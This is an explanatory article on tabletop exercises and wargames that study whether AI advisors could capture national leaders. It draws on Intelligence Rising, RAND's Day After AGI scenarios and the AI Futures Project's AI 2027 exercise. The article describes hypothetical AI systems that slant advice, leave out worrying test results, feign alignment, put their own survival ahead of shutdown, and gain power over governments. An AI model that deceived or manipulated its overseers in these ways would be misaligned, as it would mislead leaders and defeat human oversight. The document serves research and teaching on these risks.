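# Tabletop exercises and wargames about AI advisors who influence national leaders

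## What these exercises are and what they are asked to show

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people play roles and decide how to act as a scenario unfolds. The method descends from the wargames that Prussian officers used to teach strategy in the late eighteenth century, and people in business, medicine and politics have since adopted versions of it. Researchers have run such exercises about AI since 2017, with participants playing governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves. Researchers can use these games to explore whether an AI that advises a president or a party leadership could come to steer them.

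An AI advisor here means an AI system that a leader or the leader's staff consults on decisions. People worry about capture, in which the leader's decisions come to serve the advisor's goals where these differ from the leader's own. There is little direct evidence about capture, and much of it consists of participants' accounts of games they played in.

A wargame is an exercise in which players' decisions meet opposition and change what happens next. Many tabletop exercises are wargames in this sense, even when they don't involve a war. Usage varies, though. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on their own game, Intelligence Rising, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which classes tabletop exercises as mid-sized wargames. The smaller type is the decision game, in which players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt and their decisions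 don't alter the scenario. The larger type is the full-scale wargame, which can last more than a week and take a year to prepare. Practitioners at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States instead distinguish wargames, which rely on abstraction, from exercises with real ships and equipment.

The facilitator runs the game, narrates events and usually decides what players' actions achieve. Deciding whether an action succeeds is called adjudication, and it can be done by rule, by dice, by the facilitator's judgement or by the players' own reactions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes free-form games in which outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how AI and politics work. Each turn represented one or two years and consisted of negotiation, private actions, public actions and an update on the state of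 the world. In other games, each round covers less time. The AI researcher Steven Adler, who played the AI in a run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, reports 30-minute rounds that each covered a few months. He began by rolling dice to determine his character's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own preservation ahead of humanity's good.

In an invented round, the president must decide whether to connect a company's newest model to military networks. She asks the AI player (the human participant who plays the AI) for advice, with her chief of staff listening. The AI player, who has drawn goals like Adler's, recommends the connection, dwells on a rival's progress and leaves out a worrying test result. The chief of staff objects. The president wavers, then approves the link on the condition that it is reviewed monthly. The facilitator rules that the reviewers find nothing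 and announces that three months have passed, and the AI enters the next round with new access. The person playing the president determined whether the advice was persuasive by reacting to it, but the facilitator alone decided whether the review would catch anything.

### The claim under test

The idea that an AI could gain power by advising people breaks into four steps:

1. Leaders come to rely on an AI advisor.
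2. The advisor's goals differ from theirs.
3. Its advice moves their decisions.
4. Those decisions give it more power.

Any of these can fail without the others, and a game rarely tests all of them. If dice or a briefing sheet make the AI misaligned (its goals differ from those its developers intended), the organisers have assumed misalignment, and the game cannot show that real systems will be misaligned. What players do can still provide evidence about the reliance, the persuasion and the transfer of power.

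*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the claim as a detailed story. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario on April 3, 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, towards AI far beyond human ability, and splits in late 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. According to the project's *AI 2027* page, the scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave 2027 as the most likely single year for such AI, with somewhat later medians, but the part of the plot about advice does not depend on the date.

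People in that plot first come to rely on AI for good reasons. Staff at OpenBrain are wary of deferring to a model called Agent-3, but less so as it builds a strong record on short-term decisions. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get access to a much stronger model, Agent-5, and almost all of them talk to it for hours a day. Its predecessor has secretly built it to gain power for the AIs. Agent-5 slants its advice, arranges favours between politicians and plays down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. Officials give it more autonomy because it is useful. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always approve what it recommends.

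AI 2027 deliberately has Agent-5 do ordinary lobbying rather than talk anyone into betraying their country, because it is uncertain whether even a superintelligence could do that to a typical person. The scenario suggests that its story would hold even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is convenient for a game designer, because a human player can lobby but cannot imitate superhuman persuasion. It also makes the outcome depend more on circumstances. The committee that oversees OpenBrain had decided months earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China was close behind. A president in a game that starts from those conditions is already inclined to say yes.

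*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. Tabletop exercises informed the scenario as a whole, so the number of exercises does not show how many times an AI advisor came to control a president. The scenario in turn became the starting point for the group's later exercises.

### Telling capture from its neighbours

A leader who follows an AI's advice all day may simply be getting good advice. The slowdown ending, also by the AI Futures Project, includes an example. OpenBrain retreats to a more transparent design, and its researchers manage to align a model of that kind. OpenBrain then uses that model to develop Safer-3, a more capable system whose reasoning humans can no longer simply read. The president consults Safer-3 on geopolitics, and it sets out three broad strategies, from doing nothing to making a deal with China. He talks to his human advisors and the oversight committee, then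 chooses to race for victory.

Later in the same ending, the two countries hold a summit. Some of the Americans have earpieces that connect them to a trustworthy successor of Safer-3, and the Chinese delegates have laptops linked to DeepCent-2, which is secretly misaligned and soon offers to betray their country. The AIs steer the talks on both sides. An observer would see both delegations relying on their AIs about equally, so how often a leader follows advice is a poor measure of capture. One would also need to know the advisor's goals and what the leader would have decided without it. The goals are easier to know in a game than in the real world because the organisers assign them. In the games that Avin and colleagues ran, a debrief straight after play revealed whatever had been hidden. But one can only guess what the president would have done otherwise unless somebody runs the game again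 with a different advisor.

Over-reliance on AI is another related problem, and it has its own wargames. Yuna Wong, a policy researcher, has designed and run games on the dangers of trusting AI too much, according to *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview published by RAND, the American research organisation where she worked. Such trust can do harm even when the AI has no aims, as when an officer accepts a wrong answer because the last fifty were right. These errors may fall in any direction, whereas errors under capture should tend to favour the advisor's aims. A single run with two or three big decisions gives little chance of detecting that tendency.

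Flattery falls between the two. AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as telling users what they want to hear and agreeing with whatever politics it thinks they hold, and classes it as misaligned but not scheming against anyone. Such advice distorts decisions and may deepen reliance on the system, but capture also requires that those decisions give the system power. Organisers who plan to count cases of capture should decide beforehand whether to include flattery.

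A person could also use an AI to manipulate a leader. *AI 2027* describes executives who might build secret loyalties into a model, so that it gives their rivals advice that looks helpful but has been secretly sabotaged. The president's experience could be the same as under capture, but a person benefits, and the defences differ. In the slowdown ending, the committee opens the logs of all use of the model to every member and gives both major parties equal access to the model's campaign advice. Those rules keep the members from using the AI against one another, but they would do less against an advisor that misleads all of them.

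### Why use a game at all

There is no documented case of a head of government losing control of policy to an AI advisor. History has examples of royal favourites and overmighty ministers, but none of them could advise most of a government at once, as the AI Agent-5 does in the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* compares its forecasting task to predicting a third world war, but with even less precedent, and notes that the American military still finds it worthwhile to game a conflict over Taiwan. Valeriano and Jensen (2021) argue more generally in *Wargaming for Social Science* that games recreate interdependent foreign-policy decisions, which lets researchers collect data on events they could not otherwise observe.

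Whether a president takes an AI's advice depends on what Beijing has just done, what the company promises and whether the chief of staff objects, and the advisor can adapt to all of them. That dependence is the better argument for a game over an essay, because an analyst working alone decides what every actor does and can make them all fit the story. Avin and colleagues borrow a list of conditions that make a problem suitable for role-play: key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several actors, the available choices are poorly known, large organisations may have to work together, big changes are likely, and the decision makers are in conflict. The advisor problem meets all of these conditions fairly well.

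There is some evidence that having players interact improves forecasts. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices forecast decisions in conflicts very badly when asked to imagine themselves in the other person's position. People who played the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to what the real parties had done. But those conflicts were between humans, and their outcomes were known. The finding supports having people play a president, a rival leader and a chief executive, but it gives no comparable support for having a person play the AI. Nobody can yet check the results of a game about AI advisors against real events.

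The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, values games for understanding the behaviour and choices that lead to an outcome, and does not claim that they predict outcomes. On that view, a run in which the president hands over the military networks may reveal a good deal about which argument the player found hard to refuse, if someone recorded it, but it is weak evidence of how likely this is in Washington.

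### What a game can be for

The value of a result depends on what the organisers set out to do. According to a summary by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at RAND, distinguished four purposes of policy games in 2020. Organisers can use a game to explore a system, by drawing out experts' ideas of how a problem works and may develop, or to compare how players' decisions change when their situation does. They can also use one to look for new options that break with current practice, or to evaluate what participants do against some standard. Teaching is a fifth purpose, which Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, lists alongside exploration and analysis as a main use of wargames.

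Comparing runs under different conditions comes closest to a test of capture. Organisers could run the same scenario many times, giving the AI player the president's own goals in half the runs and rival goals in the other half, without telling the leader players (those who play heads of government or their inner circle) which goals it has. If decisions shift towards the rival goals in the runs where the AI player has them, its advice influenced those decisions. The same design could vary whether the president has a second source of advice or how close the foreign competitor is. It needs enough runs for differences between individual players to average out, which is hard to arrange when each run requires many busy people.

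Evaluation could also produce narrower evidence. The organisers would set a standard in advance, for instance that a careful president asks what an advisor stands to gain or has someone check its claims, and then record which players meet it. This measures whether players guard against slanted advice. Someone has to justify the standard, and a president who meets it may still lose the game.

Exploring a system mostly produces hypotheses. Players may find a route to influence that no analyst had written down, which is useful, but one run shows only that a few people found the route plausible. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, written for decision-makers who commission games, draws a similar distinction based on the kind of question a game addresses. Broad, open questions tend to generate areas for future analysis, while focused ones tend to generate more specific hypotheses.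 In a game meant to find new options, players usually take the danger of capture as given and look for ways to respond. They may find a safeguard, which could then be tested by comparing conditions.

Much of the practice is teaching. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as designed primarily for teaching, though they also find it useful for exploring possible futures. A teaching game can succeed without producing any evidence about capture, because its purpose is to improve participants' understanding. Teaching and gathering evidence can also conflict. A facilitator who wants officials to feel how an advisor might fool them has good reason to let the deception succeed, but that ruling would prevent the run from testing whether the deception would have worked.

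## Choosing how the AI takes part in the game

Once organisers know what their game is for, they have to decide what the AI will be in it. They can write it into the rules as a technology that players develop and deploy, or make it an event that players respond to, such as an attack or a breakthrough. They can also have a participant or a language model play the AI.

How the AI takes part largely determines which parts of the claim about capture a game can test. If the AI gives no advice during play, nobody can learn whether its advice would have influenced anyone. The organisers can still learn a good deal about the conditions in which leaders receive advice, such as how rushed they are and how little they can check.

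| Form of the AI | Who decides what it does | What the game can show about capture | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the rules | The players who build it, with dice and the facilitator | Whether competition and lack of time push leaders towards relying on AI or deploying it despite known risks | Whether an AI's advice would change a decision |
| An event | The organisers, mostly before play | What leaders want to know in a crisis, whom they ask, and what powers they would grant | How an advisor would adapt to their doubts |
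| A role for a person (AI player) | The participant, within assigned goals | Which arguments and bargains move leader players, and what power the AI gains as a result | Whether real systems would have those goals, or would persuade as well as this person did |
| A role for a language model (model player) | The model, under the organisers' instructions | How an existing model advises in a given role, over many runs | How a later model would advise, or how people would react if models play the leaders too |

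Unlike a rule or a prepared event, a person or language model playing the AI can answer an objection or offer a deal. The AI Futures Project gives the role to a person, as in the run that Adler played. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, describes a system for games with language models and emphasizes cooperation between people and AI over full automation.

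Designers can also mix the forms. A person might supply the AI's arguments while the rules determine what the AI can technically do. The organisers then need to keep the two separate. For example, if dice decide whether the AI can copy itself out of a data centre, the AI player's eloquence should not affect the roll.

### Intelligence Rising: the AI as part of the rules

Intelligence Rising is a well-documented game in which players build the AI. Avin, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea after taking part in a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017 that did not end well, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. He and his colleagues later wrote rules for their free-form game. The rules made play more consistent and required less expertise from the facilitator.

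The early structured version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020 had eight players. The American and Chinese governments each had a president and a defence chief, while Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI research. Later versions kept two state teams and two company teams, but other firms, such as Microsoft or Baidu, could replace Alphabet or Tencent. Teams usually had two or three members.

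After negotiating, each team chooses two policy actions for the turn, which usually represents two years. Teams describe the actions in their own words and can choose almost anything they could plausibly do, from proposing a treaty to launching a cyberattack. Each team also divides its AI research capacity among projects. Teams commit to these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they may keep some of them secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' choices at once.

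Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the limit of two policy actions is meant to make attention scarce. A government that uses one action on an election and the other on Taiwan has none left for AI that turn. Real presidents have large staffs and can do more than two things in two years, but they also have to choose what gets their personal attention.

Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Soft power is roughly the ability to win others over, hard power is military strength, and cyber power covers hacking and defence against it. The facilitator uses these numbers when ruling on policy actions. If the American government tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may call for a contest of soft power between the two, which represents the company's challenge in court.

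Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. In the online version, which the designers developed from 2020, the tree has one branch for AI that models language and the world and another for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Products bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. If they don't, a shared score for global stability tends to fall.

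At the fourth and highest level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, or a broad set of AI services that together can do comparable work.

A team that deploys such a system then rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Teams can research safety technologies beforehand. The facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged the degree of safety. If several teams deploy in the final turn, each makes its own roll, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. In a hypothetical case where two teams each have a 70 per cent chance of a safe system, the chance that both are safe is only 49 per cent. Teams typically still have to roll even when the states have agreed to slow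 down and kept to the agreement.

That roll decides whether the AI is safe, but it comes at the end of the game, after the leaders have made nearly all their decisions. Capture requires a misaligned advisor to be present while the leaders are still making those decisions.

Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2024 study lists an AI system among the roles, so these games provide evidence about the situation leaders are in but not about how an AI player affects them. The free-form games had a wider range of roles, including advocacy groups, militaries and bodies such as the United Nations, but Avin and colleagues name no AI among them either. In at least one of those games, manipulation came up as something people used AI to do.

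Later descriptions give no sign of a change. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflects newer research on governing advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with that addition from their study. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) still describes teams that represent governments and technology companies, with another company added if there are more players. CSER's page lists "elected officials and their AI advisors" among the characters, but in context "AI advisors" most likely means people who advise politicians about AI.

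A designer could write an AI advisor into rules like these. For example, any government that adopts an advisory system could get a third policy action each turn, while the facilitator secretly rolls to see whether the system is misaligned. If it is, one of the government's three actions each turn is quietly diverted to help the AI. The players know the odds before they choose whether to adopt the system. This rule would test reliance fairly well, because government teams lack attention and the extra action would tempt them. It would not test persuasion, because the action is diverted whatever the president thinks of the advice.

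### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and had 20 to 60 participants each. Existing groups arranged the other 38, which usually had eight to twelve participants. These groups included university courses, think tanks, AI companies and two insurance companies. At least 39 of the 43 games had some participants who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The study has no category for government bodies, although three games fall under "other".

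The findings come from three facilitators, who also helped design the game. They were supposed to fill in a form about the main events after each game, but did so for 17 of the 43. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, gave each of them a summary of their own forms to refresh their memories. Each facilitator then wrote separate answers to three questions about lessons for policymakers, recurring behaviour in the games and changes in their own views. Saeri led a session in which they grouped the answers. The results are therefore shared impressions of what tends to happen, with few exact counts.

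Government teams seemed slow. They mostly reacted to problems that existing AI products had caused, and some were still busy with misinformation or data governance while companies were pursuing mass automation. In an example from the study, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. This finding is partly a result of the rules, because the designers had companies race ahead unless governments acted early, but players also seldom broke out of the pattern.

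People on government teams also often struggled to come up with regulations that would work, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues take as a reason for outside experts to advise governments early. The same difficulty would make it easier for an AI advisor to gain influence. A president with two actions to take and no proposal of her own is likely to welcome an advisor that always has one ready, and she has little basis for judging what it proposes.

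Elections made the shortage of attention worse. The American team faces one every two turns, and the facilitator rolls dice to decide the outcome, taking into account factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. In the turn before an election, players sometimes used their actions only to improve their party's chances. Even governments that acted firmly on AI safety early in a game sometimes turned their attention elsewhere later.

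The companies are the closest thing in these games to advisors with their own interests. They spent a fair amount of time persuading both their own government and its rival that AI and AI safety were important, but then tended to ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to pay for it. American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. A company could even sign a treaty restricting research and secretly continue that research.

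Much of what the companies told governments about the risks may well have been true, but it also served the companies' interests, because a government that accepted it might fund safety work that they would otherwise have had to pay for. An AI advisor could likewise benefit from giving accurate warnings if the remedy would enlarge its own role. The facilitators do not report how often such lobbying changed a government's decision, so the games show that interested parties try to advise leaders, but not how well it works.

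Late in many games, the United States formed a partnership with its AI companies that often let the companies decide whether to deploy the final system. The government kept its armed forces, which it could use to protect the companies. No AI had persuaded the government to accept this arrangement. According to the facilitators, the companies had grown so large that they could resist stronger forms of control.

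The most striking result is that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although in almost all the games the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait. Many players knew about those concerns and had discussed them earlier in the game. The race explains some of this, since a rival might deploy first. The format may explain some of it too, because players who have spent four hours working towards a powerful AI probably want to see what it does, and the deaths in the story are not real. The result should not be read as a forecast that no company or government would ever wait.

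It is still a useful baseline for anyone who plans to add an AI player. If teams deploy without an AI urging them to, an AI player who argues for deployment can hardly raise the rate, and the organisers might credit persuasion for a decision the team would have made anyway. They would learn more if the AI player argued for delay, or if they studied a decision that players disagree on when no AI is involved.

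### RAND's Day After AGI exercises: the AI as an event

RAND's Day After AGI exercises present decisions of that second kind. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. They have to recommend a response to an ongoing crisis involving advanced AI. The designers chose this form because they think the government is more likely to make AGI policy in response to crises than by legislating in advance.

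*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session that needs no preparation and has ten to sixteen participants. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions, and the group then discusses its aims and a set of options that its staff has supposedly prepared. In the second turn, the expert returns with news, usually bad, and the discussion starts again. At the end, the facilitator asks the participants what they now think of their first response.

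The organisers write the scenario in advance, so the first recommendation has little effect on the second turn. That makes these tabletop exercises rather than wargames. They are also about the leader's inner circle, since nobody plays the president who receives the advice. A session about capture could therefore show a committee being misled, but not the president's decision or the power an AI might gain from it.

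RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario, which depicts a race to AGI, six times. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support and claims that it has already passed a threshold for AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that participants often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. Some identified ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data.

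Participants disagreed about how hard to race China on AI. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Others gave more weight to the danger AI posed to humanity, and were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead favoured more aggressive measures, which would have required the government to cut short its normal procedures.

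All of them had to judge technical claims they could not easily check. The company asking for help was itself claiming to have reached AGI, and people disagreed about what the term meant. Participants wanted the government to have its own means of assessing such claims. If it has none, an advisor might change the committee's whole recommendation by shifting its view on a single question, whether being first gives a lasting advantage. This is an inference from how the participants reasoned, and Predd and colleagues do not report anyone attempting it.

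Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin that takes control of vehicles, drones and other machines across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, in the second turn, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories.

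RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials took part in the fourth run, and no other run had more than three. Some of the officials had served as deputy secretaries or in comparable posts, so these groups were closer to real leaders' circles than most groups that have played Intelligence Rising.

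In the first turn, the participants' recommendations depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They did not think they could do both. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

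Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to work with other countries, including China, and to strike back at the agents. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and they were unsure which would work. They asked for ways to shut down vulnerable systems selectively and to analyse AI models quickly, perhaps with the companies that build them. In all four runs, at least some participants argued that the country would need its own AI to defend against such attacks.

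That last request is the closest thing to evidence about reliance from these runs. When AI agents were out of control, some experienced participants wanted more AI on their own side, and under that much pressure they might have given it wide authority. But they were asking for defensive tools, and nobody had to decide how far to trust such a tool's assessment of the situation.

Smith and colleagues describe no AI advisor to the committee, which got its advice from human staff and expert briefers. The rogue agents did not communicate. Participants saw this as a problem and wanted to understand the agents' motives better so that they could try to talk to them. If the agents had been able to talk, they could have offered terms or blamed another country, and the committee would have had to decide whether to believe them. Predd and colleagues' summary of Two Moonshots mentions no AI advice either,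 but the summary is too brief to rule it out.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities proposed after a later scenario in the series. Smith and colleagues plan further runs of Robot Insurgency in which the committee might have new tools, such as a quick way to find out who was behind an attack. This would let them see how a tool changes the discussion.

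The same design would also work for comparing honest and slanted AI advice. Some committees would get an accurate report from an AI system that traces attacks, while others would get one that plays down signs of a rogue AI and dwells on evidence against China. The organisers would compare how often each group recommended action against China, and two-hour sessions would make it easier to hold enough runs. They would still have to decide what happens when a participant questions the report. If the facilitator improvises the system's answers, they become an AI player, and committees in the same group will no longer all get the same advice.

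## Running a game in which a person plays the AI

When a person plays the AI, the organisers have to decide the AI's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and whom it can talk to. The main public example is the AI Futures Project's exercise. In an appeal for funding, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported about 35 runs and plans for several sessions with senior officials in Washington. The exercise takes four hours and works for eight to fourteen people, according to the project's *About Us*. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

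The project does not appear to have published the rules. People who want to run the exercise, or have the project run it for them, fill in a form. Outsiders know the procedure from short descriptions, session announcements and a few players' accounts. These leave out the briefing sheets, the odds of each set of AI goals and any guidance on private conversations. Anyone who builds a similar game without the project's help has to supply these parts, and their choices affect how much influence the AI player can gain.

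### Casting and briefing

On June 24, 2025, Adler described in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, a run with about a dozen participants around a conference table. The president and the chief of staff sat across from him, and one man played the entire AI safety community. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists a similar cast for a session in Montréal: the American government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and an AI company with separate roles for its leadership and its safety team.

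The chief of staff is a valuable role in a game about AI advice because it gives the president a human advisor who can object. Organisers with only eight players may want to cut the role, but the AI player would then face a lone president, who is probably easier to influence than a real one with a large staff.

Players should act as their characters realistically would, given what those characters know and want, rather than try to win. *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, an essay about a larger game on the same theme, considers giving each team its own victory conditions, with everyone else losing if the AI achieves its goal. That might make the game more satisfying, but the president would then know that the AI is an opponent. Asking players to be realistic avoids this, though they must rely on their own idea of how a president behaves.

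The briefing also sets the starting position. The project says play begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it thinks its forecast is nowhere near robust after that point, and it expects governments to consider extreme moves soon afterwards. The Montréal session starts in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee.

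With either starting point, the organisers still have to decide how much the president already relies on AI. If they tell her in the briefing that her staff consult it every day, they have assumed the first step of the claim about capture. If they tell her nothing about this, the AI player must build that reliance within a few rounds. Starting without it better tests whether leaders come to rely on an advisor, but leaves less time to see what the advisor does with their trust.

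### The value draw

The dice roll that gave Adler's character its goals is an example of a value draw, a random step that decides what the AI player wants. His AI was not evil, but it put its own survival ahead of humanity's good when the two conflicted. An advisor with such goals could give honest advice on tariffs or Taiwan for most of the game. Its advice would become slanted when the president considered replacing it or shutting it down, so the scenario needs to include such a decision.

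Organisers could assign the AI's goals instead of drawing them at random. That would suit a teaching session, where a harmless AI might leave the players with nothing to discover. A draw prevents the AI player from choosing whichever goals would be most fun, and it gives the leader players real uncertainty. Some runs will also have an AI with good intentions, which the organisers can compare with the others.

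Drawing the AI's goals at random can produce an unhelpful mix when there are few runs. If each draw has a one-in-three chance of giving the AI goals that its developers did not intend, there is about a 9 per cent chance that all six runs in a set will have a well-behaved AI. An organiser with only six runs could instead assign unintended goals to three of them and draw only the order.

Organizers can choose whether to tell the leader players that the AI's goals were drawn at random. Players who aren't told will rely on their expectations of an AI in such a game, and those who have read *AI 2027* will probably expect betrayal. Telling players that some of the possible goals are harmless gives them a reason to take good advice seriously, but it may also prompt them to question the AI more than a busy president would. A reasonable compromise is to announce the draw but keep the odds and the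 result secret, since real leaders know that an AI might be misaligned but nobody can give them a reliable probability.

The facilitator usually needs to know whether the AI is misaligned, for example to decide what the company's safety team finds if it tests the model. But a facilitator who knows that the AI is misaligned may start making rulings that produce a better story. A second organiser could handle the tests so that the facilitator can judge other actions without knowing the AI's goals.

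### Rounds and growing capability

The Montréal version has 30-minute rounds like those in Adler's game, and each covers one to three months. If briefing and debrief take one of the four hours, there is time for six rounds, which cover six to eighteen months of the story. A group in Munich that adapted the exercise planned ten-minute turns that each cover one month. Shorter turns allow more decisions but leave less time for an advisor to win anyone's confidence.

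The facilitator plays everyone who has no player of their own, which is why the Montréal community calls this role "Reality". The facilitator also rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Together, these tasks are a lot of work for one person. A commenter on *thoughts on ai safety megagame design* who had played in an AI Futures game of more than six hours wished for accurate responses to players' creative strategies, but felt that the facilitator only had time for quick, improvised rulings.

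The AI becomes more capable as the months pass in the story. In Adler's run, his character improved every round, including at training even more powerful AI systems. But Adler still had only human abilities, and he acknowledged that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would come up with.

The facilitator can make up for this by ruling more generously on what the AI attempts as the game goes on. This works well for hacking or research, where the player can name an aim and leave the method vague, but less well for advice. If the facilitator tells the president that the AI's argument is irresistible, the president's agreement is no longer evidence that the argument was persuasive.

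Another solution is to have several people play the AI. In The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix with about 40 players, a team of three played it. A commenter on the same essay suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, because a crowd could work through far more ideas than the human players. Several people could also talk to several leaders at once, but they would have to agree on a plan and keep their stories consistent. The Endgame's testers were unsure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or people misusing AI models.

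*The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* (Kokotajlo, 2023) announced a game in which all the players act together as one misaligned AI, while the facilitator controls the humans who oppose it. Such a game could produce ideas for how an AI might approach a president, but it cannot show how a player in the role of a leader would respond, because no player has that role.

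Organisers must also decide how much the other players learn about the AI's progress. The megagame essay proposes that AI players begin more or less as spectators and gain abilities as better models come into use, while their level stays private. This secrecy fits the worry that people may notice a dangerous AI too late. But if leaders learn nothing, they have no sensible basis for deciding how much authority to give the AI. The facilitator could give test results to the company's players and let them decide what to tell the president. The results might understate what the AI can do, and the company would have its own reasons for sharing or withholding them.

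### What the AI hears and whom it talks to

Seating everyone around one table is the simplest arrangement, but the AI player then hears the president and chief of staff discuss whether to shut the system down. That may be realistic in a government that uses AI for everything. Readers of *AI 2027* have argued about a similar problem in the story, where a committee decides to lock the memory that an AI relies on. One reader asked how the committee could have prepared this in secret if the same AI was in charge of cybersecurity.

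Alternatively, the AI player can hear only the conversations in which somebody is using AI. This takes a second room and some discipline, but it makes consulting the advisor a real choice. A president who wants the AI to take minutes would have to let the AI player into the room, and could talk privately only by giving up that help.

The AI player also needs to know whether inventing facts is allowed. A real advisor would have read intelligence reports and test scores that do not exist in the game, so a ban would leave the AI player with very little to say. But if there are no limits on invention, leader players cannot tell a false claim from part of the scenario. The AI player can tell the facilitator privately which claims are false. If a leader player then has a claim checked, perhaps by using up an action, the facilitator can give a consistent answer.

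Private conversations matter because they let the AI tell each leader something different. A person can't do this on the scale of Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. In a game of twelve, an AI player who divides a 30-minute round equally among the other eleven has less than three minutes for each. Written messages can reach more people, and copying them to the facilitator leaves a record. Assistants who share the AI player's instructions could also hold several conversations at once.

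Requiring the AI to speak in front of the whole group saves time and gives the chief of staff a chance to respond to every argument. It makes influence harder to gain, so an AI player who succeeds has passed a tougher test. But it rules out the route to influence that worries people most, in which officials each hear separate advice and never compare it. A game about capture probably needs some private access, with someone taking notes.

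### Ending and debrief

The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end when somebody develops superintelligence. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others, and in some the government has let the leading company take over. Every run includes cyberattacks, and a few escalate into a third world war. Such an ending shows who holds power, but not whether the president gave it away because of the AI's advice or because of something China did.

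In the debrief, leader players should first write down what they thought the AI wanted and which of their decisions its advice had changed. The AI player should reveal the draw and the false claims only afterwards, because leader players who know the advisor was misaligned may wrongly remember having doubted it all along.

Confidentiality can limit what outsiders learn from a game. One player who described two of the project's games could not reveal their own role or who they played with, because the Chatham House Rule lets participants use what they learn but not disclose who said it or who was there. Officials probably speak more freely on those terms. Organisers who also want evidence could get everyone to agree beforehand to an anonymous log of the main decisions and the advice that preceded them.

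### Plan A and Optimal China

The same player took part in two variants that changed how a government behaved. In one, which resembled what the project calls Plan A, the American executive branch was much more competent and more worried about AI than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible.

The project developed the idea in print later, or was already doing so. *AI 2040: Plan A* came out on July 9, 2026, and Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the project presents it as a strategic scenario rather than a prediction. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China agree in the scenario to pause developing new models in 2029 but keep using existing ones, and most other countries join a consortium by 2030.

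In "Optimal China", China's government is the competent and worried one, and it considers both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behave as the players expect them to in real life. The AI player draws goals from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. Play begins about nine months before superintelligence, and each round covers one to three months, so there are three to nine rounds before it arrives.

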